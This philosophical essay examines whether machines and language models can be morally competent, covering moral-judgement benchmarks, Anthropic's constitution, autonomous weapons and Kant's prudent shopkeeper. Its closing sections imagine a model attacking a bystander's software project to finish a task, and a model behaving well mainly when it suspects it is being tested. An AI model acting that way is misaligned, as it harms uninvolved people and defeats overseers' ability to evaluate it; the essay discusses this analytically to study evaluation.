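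The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such results do not show what people think they show. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to May's university magazine, UAB Reporter (2026). A model might perform well only because its training text contained the standard dilemmas together with other people's answers. The paper calls this the "facsimile problem", according to Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*.

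One remedy is to invent cases that nobody has discussed. In the paper's example, artificial insemination makes a father a half-brother in his own family. This would happen if his own father donated the sperm for his child. A model that relied on superficial similarity might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

Another way to test a model is to vary the details of a case. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding plans for her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge should change the verdict on learning about the party, but not on learning that the lie was told on a Tuesday. A test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a model that never changed its verdict would pass if all the changes were irrelevant, and one that always changed it would pass if they were all relevant.

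Language models have failed tests that change irrelevant details of a prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) used dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and varied how the prompt labelled the options. Very subtle changes to the labels could reverse conclusions about what a model preferred. May and his co-authors mention another study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply. If supervenience is true, two prompts that describe the same act in the same circumstances deserve the same moral verdict, so when a model gives opposite answers, at least one must be wrong, whatever the right theory of morality is.

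These failures are real but easy to exaggerate. Some of the models in the study of driverless cars were small and are now very old. People's moral judgements also depend on how an experimenter asks the question, as they did in the experiments on dogs and vehicles, but we don't conclude from this that they lack moral concepts.

A different weakness is more relevant to Graff's argument. In most tests, someone has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in a short paragraph. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than ordinary people on the usual short cases, but several did significantly worse than people in a second experiment, where the morally relevant facts were mixed with many irrelevant details. This is harder because the relevant facts are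 easy to miss. A long email about an office party might mention, between the parking and the menu, that the new colleague has just stopped drinking. A morally sensitive reader would notice that line without being asked about it.

This is the best evidence so far for a gap of the kind that Graff predicts. It does not show that the gap is permanent, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones handle long documents much better. Finding out whether newer models are also better at noticing what matters would require repeating the experiment.

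Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers and found too much emphasis on whether models reach the "correct" verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning instead, using 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. It found that a model's results on mathematics and coding tests did not predict its results on this one. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that each test defines moral competence differently, so the tests lead to different conclusions. May himself doubts that any current model is morally competent, but the paper's argument supports only the weaker claim that we don't know whether any model is if nobody has an adequate test.

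### Ordinary words in a constitution

At least one company, Anthropic, already relies on its model's grasp of moral words without defining them for it. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how it wants the model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to be good, wise and honest, but gives no special definitions of the ethical words, explaining that it means by them whatever people ordinarily mean. It also leaves open what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise mostly prefers Claude to use judgement rather than follow fixed rules.

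This is how parents use moral words with their children, and it avoids defining a moral word by a proxy. It would not have worked with Guarini's network, for which "innocents" was an arbitrary code. It can work with a language model only because training has already connected the word "honest" with millions of examples of how people use it.

Leaving the words undefined does not remove proxies altogether, though. *Governing AI through character* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, points out that words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups. If somebody asks how many painkillers are dangerous, an answer that helps a worried parent may harm a person in despair. To train a model on such cases, a company has to rank or score possible answers. The analysis calls this "moral compression", because it turns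 a disagreement between people into a label or a number. During training, the score stands in for honesty or harmlessness much as the cost of care stood in for need in the hospital program, and it can go wrong in similar ways.

### What success would show

Suppose a language model applied "cruel" and "unjust" to new cases as well as the wisest people do, in every test anyone could devise. Jackson and his colleagues might take this to confirm that moral terms follow a descriptive pattern, since a finite program would have learned one. But the model might instead have learned a pattern in how people talk about morality.

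Unlike McDowell's outsider, a language model learns from novels, apologies, court judgments and family arguments in which people call one another heartless and explain why. If the teacher reads out the pupil's love letter, the model can draw on thousands of passages that link public embarrassment with evaluative words such as "humiliating" and "spiteful". A defender of shapelessness can therefore accept that the model succeeds and say that it has learned from insiders.

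An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Developers could remove every evaluative word from a model's training text, then give the model a few hundred descriptions of acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". If it could still classify new acts correctly, that would be much better evidence for a descriptive pattern. The evidence would not be conclusive, because writers show what they think is important by what they choose to mention, and deleting words like "spiteful" would not undo that choice.

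Even a descriptive pattern would not be a physical one. A written account of the two weapons thieves can include what each of them wanted, because the writer has already found out. Programs can now describe a film of them in words, and a language model could then reason about the description, but the description will not include the men's aims unless something in the film reveals them. A high score on a written test is very little evidence about how well a weapon would identify innocent people, because whoever wrote the test has already done what sensors are worst at, which is finding out what people intend.

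Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine trained to predict people's moral judgements does not thereby make any of its own. Someone who makes a moral judgement can always ask whether something everybody approves of is really good, which is Moore's open question again. Sparks thinks the same objection applies to machines that learn without principles, and he worries that they would preserve the opinions of imperfect people at a particular time.

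A developer should be able to test part of this by training a model only on texts from before 1750, when most European writers took slavery for granted, and then trying to argue it out of that opinion. The argument could draw on what their authors wrote about cruelty, theft and the treatment of captives. A model that could only report the prevailing view would have learned the opinions of the period, whereas one that came to reject slavery for consistent reasons would have learned something more like the concept of injustice. People have often used that concept to argue against the opinions of their own time.

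### Theories that take too long to apply

An exact moral theory might be no use to a machine even if somebody found one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies how much time and memory a computer would need to apply the main moral theories, and illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient you like is quick, but you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. To be sure of making the best salad, you have to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are:

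2ⁿ − 1 possible salads

For 30 ingredients, that is 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one per second.

Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose a council wants to do the most good and has 30 possible projects, each of which may help or hinder the others. A new clinic does more good with a bus route to it and less with another clinic next door. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would get through them all in about a second. With 80 projects, it would need about 38 million years. If the projects can interact in any way, no shortcut is certain to find the best choice, because any combination the computer skipped might have been the best.

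Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by theories about consequences, duties and virtues become unmanageable in similar ways, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the results mostly concern the worst cases and the best possible answers. People face the same limits, and councils choose projects without comparing a billion combinations.

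The results do show that a successful reduction could be of little use to a programmer. "The act that produces the most happiness" might be an exact and correct description of what is right, and much shorter than Jackson's list, without enabling anyone to work out which act that is. A machine would then need a shortcut that is usually good enough, such as a trained network, which may answer in a few seconds. But if the exact answer would take millions of years to calculate, nobody can check the network's answers against it to find out how often they are right.

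## Following a rule without acting for its moral point

A machine that recognised and spared every innocent person might not be sparing them because they were innocent. Immanuel Kant made a similar point about people in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Overcharging would damage the reputation that a busy shop depends on, and the shopkeeper may be honest only for that reason. If he is, Kant says, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty.

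### Duty, profit and sympathy

Kant took the same view of people who help others because they enjoy it. He thought they deserved praise and encouragement, but that their acts had no moral worth, unlike those of a man too deep in his own grief to feel for others who helps them anyway because he ought to. A good reason for this view is that profit and sympathy lead to the right act only when circumstances happen to be favourable. A seller who is honest only for profit loses that motive when the customer is a tourist who will never come back. In an example of Barbara Herman's, a sympathetic passer-by goes to help someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, who may be a thief.

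Miller applies Kant's distinction to robots. A robot can comply with a rule against killing by not killing, but he thinks it cannot do so for the sake of the moral rule. His main reason is that robots do not care about anyone or anything, including themselves. By caring he means a mixture of belief, intention and emotion that moves someone to act. He adds that robots have functions given to them by people, not ultimate ends they have chosen. A robot that lifts a piano on to a lorry succeeds in roughly the way a car's brakes succeed when they stop the car. Since a police officer's job consists partly of moral duties, Miller concludes that a robot could do some of an officer's tasks but could not hold the job.

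Miller cannot easily rely on Kant here, because the grieving man does the right thing without the emotions that Miller requires. Kant does think that such a man feels respect for the moral law, but this feeling comes from recognising his duty and is not how he recognises it. Miller therefore needs a separate argument that a being without emotions could not see a rule as moral, and he says only that this is arguable.

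Requiring that a rule be "understood as a moral rule" may also be too demanding. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person, even though he would not call this a moral reason. Julia Markovits similarly holds that an act has moral worth if somebody does it for the reasons that make it right. On that view, if a soldier holds his fire because the man in front of him is wounded, his act can have moral worth even if he isn't thinking about any rule. A machine would then not need the concept of duty either, but it would have to hold its fire because the man was wounded. Miller would say that the machine only reacts to whatever physical sign of a wound it has come to rely on.

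### The soldier who hates his enemies

Besides their argument from uncodifiability, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave a second argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, explains, they meant it to hold even if such weapons came to make moral decisions as well as people do. (He thinks it is unsound.)

They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group but knows he would not get away with it. Then a neighbouring country, where most people belong to that group, invades his own. He joins the army and eagerly kills as many of the invaders as he can. He shoots only soldiers and obeys all the laws of war, but every time he pulls the trigger he does it out of hatred. Purves and his colleagues think that there is something wrong with his killings, even though each victim is a legitimate target.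 They say much the same about a sociopath who hates nobody but is unable to see that a human life gives him any reason to hesitate. Their argument is then roughly:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to send someone to war who will kill for bad reasons or for no moral reason, even if he kills only legitimate targets.
2. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill and cannot act for moral reasons.
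3. So it is wrong, other things being equal, to send an autonomous weapon to war.

The first premise draws on a tradition going back to Augustine, who thought soldiers needed the right intentions as well as a just cause. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain the second premise in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They say that, on the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.

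Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can select its victims but not to an ordinary one, which can't. The selective mine might still be the better weapon overall, because it could spare civilians.

The racist soldier is a disturbing figure, but it is not clear that he wrongs the people he shoots. If one of them was firing on a village, the soldier's comrades would have had no reason to stop him from shooting that person. Such a man will probably start shooting prisoners once nobody is watching, which gives an army an excellent practical reason to keep him out. The example stipulates that this soldier won't, but we may largely ignore that when we react to it.

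Skerker and colleagues also concede that a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that weapons which cannot act for the wrong reason are morally preferable even to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

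How far this goes depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that a legitimate killing for the right reasons is not objectionable at all, that one for no reason is objectionable to degree *n*, and that one out of hatred is objectionable to a greater degree *w*. If soldiers carry out a share *q* of their killings out of hatred and the rest for the right reasons, machines are the less objectionable choice when:

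*q* > *n* / *w*

If one killing in ten is hateful, machines are preferable only if killing for no reason is less than a tenth as bad as killing out of hatred. The 2022 argument seems to treat this ratio, *n*, as zero, in which case a single hateful killing is enough to make machines preferable. Purves and his colleagues must think *n* is well above zero, since they object to the sociopath too. Nobody has offered a way to measure *n*.

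### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues offer an argument that does not depend on soldiers' usual motives. On their view, soldiers on both sides of a war can kill each other without wronging each other because each has in effect given up the right not to be attacked, but only by enemies who can appreciate the value of a human life. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can still understand what he is doing to them. A robot cannot, because it has no projects and no sense that it will die. It might obey moral rules perfectly without being able to tell how they differ from rules for sailing a boat or matching shirts and ties. The implicit contract between soldiers requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons, so it still covers a soldier who has that capacity and ignores it.

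This also helps explain how a machine could comply with the rules better than people do without understanding them. Skerker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead soldiers to break the laws of war. A soldier may take a camera for a gun, which is an empirical mistake. He may see the situation correctly but react too late, which is a practical mistake. Or he may know all the facts but weigh them wrongly, which is a moral mistake. A machine that made far fewer empirical and practical mistakes could have a better record than any soldier, even with no moral understanding.

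No soldier has signed this contract, so we have to ask what soldiers would agree to. If robots reliably recognised a surrender and frightened conscripts often didn't, a soldier who wanted to survive would have a good reason to accept robots. Skerker and colleagues also grant that a simple weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so their objection applies only to sophisticated ones. It would then be permissible to kill a soldier with a crude device and impermissible to kill him with a more discerning one, which would be hard to justify to the soldier. (They write that many people find death by robot more repugnant than death at the hands of a terrorist, and add in a footnote that one of the three of them does not.)

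### The people behind the weapon

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, attacks the second premise. He thinks it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it can be responsible. It may also have rights, in which case sending it to fight our wars could wrong it. If it is not an agent, it is something like a social institution in physical form. In a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says it makes no moral difference whether a set of collective decision procedures takes the form of software or of an office building full of workers.

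If the weapon is not an agent, the reasons behind a killing are those of the people who designed the weapon and sent it out. Whether there was a moral reason then depends, for example, on whether the commander launched it to stop an invasion or out of hatred. This seems right for a weapon that only matches readings to a target profile. It is less convincing if the weapon itself determines whom to attack, because the commander may then have no reason that concerns the particular man it kills. But an artillery officer usually doesn't know whom his shells will kill either, and few critics accuse him of killing for no reason.

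Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with its designers. If designers were parties to the contract, they say, an enemy could permissibly kill an elderly engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years earlier. This reply does little to weaken Robillard's argument, because he can point to the commander instead of the designer. He can also say that the engineer shares responsibility for what the aircraft does without being a legitimate target in her retirement.

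### Risk instead of motive

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, leave motives out almost entirely. (This is a different Simpson.) They were answering Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible for a robot's killings, and they argue that the crucial question is whether the risk that robots impose is fair. To explain what they mean by fair, they compare several policies for a population of 20 million people, some of them taken from the philosopher James Lenman:

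| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it protects most people by making a million others five times as likely to die, and those people could reasonably object. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everybody safer than doing nothing would. Simpson and Müller think good enough robots would be like G, because they would remove the risk to the soldiers they replaced and reduce it for civilians on the other side. An army could therefore use them if they put those civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk was as low as the technology allowed,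 even if it was not zero.

This is a strong argument about civilians. A villager who learned that robots were half as likely as soldiers to kill her, but would not act for the right reasons, would probably choose the robots. But Purves and his colleagues object to the killing of legitimate targets, and Simpson and Müller say only that combatants have no complaint against being killed. In effect, they deny the first premise without arguing against it. They also consider the special horror of being killed by a robot, but expect it to fade as people get used to robots.

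### Holding people to the rules

Motive may also matter less in ordinary life than Kant's distinction suggests. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) starts, like Strawson, from how people hold each other responsible, and argues that these practices depend on whether someone can comply with moral norms, not on why they comply. We can't see other people's motives and seldom ask why they did the right thing. We may praise a man for his helpfulness when he only wanted to impress bystanders.

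Blame also works partly by giving people non-moral reasons to act. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at the bar to watch the end of a match. Next time he may turn up just to avoid his friend's resentment. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that reliably followed moral norms, if anyone could build one, would be morally responsible and a member of the moral community. It would still lack what Kant called autonomy, because it would not be acting for the moral reason.

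Gogoshin's account describes praise better than blame. Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand suggests that people resent contempt and excuse accidents, even when the pain is the same. Gogoshin accepts that we look harder at motives after somebody has done wrong, but thinks we soon settle for superficial evidence. That shows that people are bad at discovering motives, not that they don't care about them. Gogoshin's account also implies that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them and so are not really responsible, which would excuse habitual fraudsters.

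Gogoshin admits that robots cannot feel guilt, and that blaming them could create a "blame vacuum". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so engineers should want robots that can interpret people's blame and respond to it. But a robot could do this as the shopkeeper does, by treating each complaint as information about what to avoid.

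### Remorse and feeling

Sparrow (2021) thinks that no machine could be moral, more because of what ethics is than because of how machines work. In an example from *Why machines cannot be moral*, a man called Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, his father's organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Most people would find this shallow, although nobody would mind if he used an app to work out his mortgage payments.

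Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can take advice but cannot hand the decision over. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what *he* decided. A machine's decisions do not belong to it in this way, because we cannot make sense of a machine feeling remorse. Sparrow thinks only a creature with an expressive face and body could convince us that its remorse was real.

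The story of Adam is a stronger objection to how he makes his decision than to the app. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt, done what she said and gone straight to bed. Requiring a face also seems too strict, since people recognise remorse in letters, though Sparrow could reply that we know letters come from people with faces. He concludes that designers and users do all the ethics involved in using AI and will be responsible for whatever their machines do. This is close to Robillard's view, although in 2007 Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did.

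Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but feels nothing. In her view, acting for moral reasons requires feeling moved by them, which is impossible for something without feelings.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees, arguing that a being without consciousness acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. The belief does not have to feel like anything, since a person can believe that Switzerland is a country without experiencing that belief. People also make moral decisions without feeling much, and sometimes have to act against their feelings. Kant's grieving man would be a good example. Véliz could answer that he has at least been moved by other people's troubles before, and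 that someone who had never been hurt could not understand what was at stake for those people. Semler thinks such a being could still know that pain is bad for those who feel it and what they will do to avoid it, and that this is enough for it to know its obligations.

This argument is about what is possible, and Semler does not think anyone has built such a being. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz co-supervised, argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs or desires and only minimal moral competence. It concludes that people should not delegate moral decisions to these systems, even if the answers are reliably right, because delegating turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

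The thesis in effect extends the right-reasons argument from weapons to every moral decision, which makes the argument less plausible. Lift doors that stop automatically for a child's arm have replaced attendants who would have stopped them for the child's sake, yet few parents object. Semler could say that the door makes no moral decision, but then we would need to know which decisions are moral.

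### When honesty stops paying

As long as honesty is profitable, the shopkeeper's motive makes no difference to his prices. To learn about his motive, we need a case where honesty and profit conflict, such as when a tourist does not recognise the coins. Another test is a case where a rule's wording conflicts with its point, as with the guide dog in the restaurant. For example, a shop assistant who had learned only to charge everyone the same might sell a child sour milk at the usual price.

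Suppose an honest shopkeeper gives tourists the right change 95 per cent of the time, a merely prudent one gives it 20 per cent of the time, and both treat their regular customers equally well. A thousand correct sales to regulars are then no evidence of honesty. But each correct sale to a tourist multiplies the odds that the shopkeeper is honest by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so three such sales raise even odds to about 107 to 1.

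The test works much less well if he suspects it is a test. Suppose that the prudent shopkeeper takes a share *s* of tourists for trading inspectors, and treats those as well as an honest man would. Each correct sale then multiplies the odds by only:

0.95 / (0.95*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*))

If *s* is 0.8, this is about 1.19, and three correct sales leave the odds at roughly 5 to 3.

Even a perfect test would only rule out some motives. A shopkeeper who never cheats a tourist is not acting for profit, but he may be honest from habit, from pride or because he fears hell. Kant thought that nobody, including the person who acted, could be certain that an act had been done from duty alone.

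### Training a model with reasons

This matters in practice to developers of language models, because they cannot train a model on every situation it will encounter. If a model has learned only which responses are rewarded, it may not behave well in situations unlike its training examples. It should do better in them if it has learned why those responses are good.

Suppose a developer tests models on fictional dilemmas that tempt them to misbehave. She trains one copy of a model on cases like those in the test, a second to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, and a third on stories about AIs that behave well. All three copies then do well on the test, but the first does badly in situations unlike the test cases, while the other two still do well.

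The result for advice would be the most interesting, because advising somebody else is unlike facing temptation oneself. Training on test cases is more like teaching a list of correct responses, and a model that had only memorised those responses should improve little at giving advice. If the stories also helped, the explanation would be less clear, because a story can show good behaviour without giving reasons for it. The models might have learned why certain acts are wrong, or they might have learned to behave like a familiar character, the trustworthy adviser. These possibilities would lead to different behaviour only in cases where such a character would usually do the wrong thing.

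A model that behaves well in one unfamiliar situation may not behave well in the next. It might give sound advice about families and money but still cheat when writing software. A developer who trained a model by giving it reasons would therefore still have to check its behaviour in each new setting.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A model might also give the right moral answer but act against it. For example, it might attack a stranger's software project to finish its task, and attack just as often when testers replay the scenario and tell it that the project belongs to a real person uninvolved in the test. Yet when they ask it separately about such an attack, it might answer that attacking would be harmful.

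People can be like this too, as when a colleague condemns gossip and then gossips. Some psychologists describe psychopaths similarly, as people who know right from wrong but don't care. Such a model's answers to moral questions would be poor evidence of how it would act, since a high score on a written test of moral judgement would not have predicted the attack.

The imagined replay is close to a test that Semler's account suggests. On that account, being responsive to moral reasons partly means that one would act differently if the morally relevant facts were different. Whether an attack will hurt a real bystander is highly relevant. If a model acted the same way after being told of a real bystander, that would be fairly good evidence that concern for the victim was not controlling what it did in that scenario. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a model may not believe what a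 tester tells it. It also would not show that such concern never guided the model, just as one theft does not show that a person is never honest.

If a later model attacked less often but remarked more often that it was being tested, some of the improvement might be like the prudent shopkeeper's good behaviour towards people he takes for inspectors. To find out how much, the testers would need scenarios the model could not distinguish from real work, and these would get harder to build as models got better at spotting tests.

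Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity, unlike that of Kant's shopkeeper, but their methods for working out what it represents are still incomplete. Better tools might show whether a model refused to attack because it represented the victim's loss or the presence of an examiner. That would answer much of what a developer needs to know, but it would not settle the dispute between Semler and Véliz, because a zombie that felt nothing would have the same internal activity as a being that felt the force of every reason it acted on.
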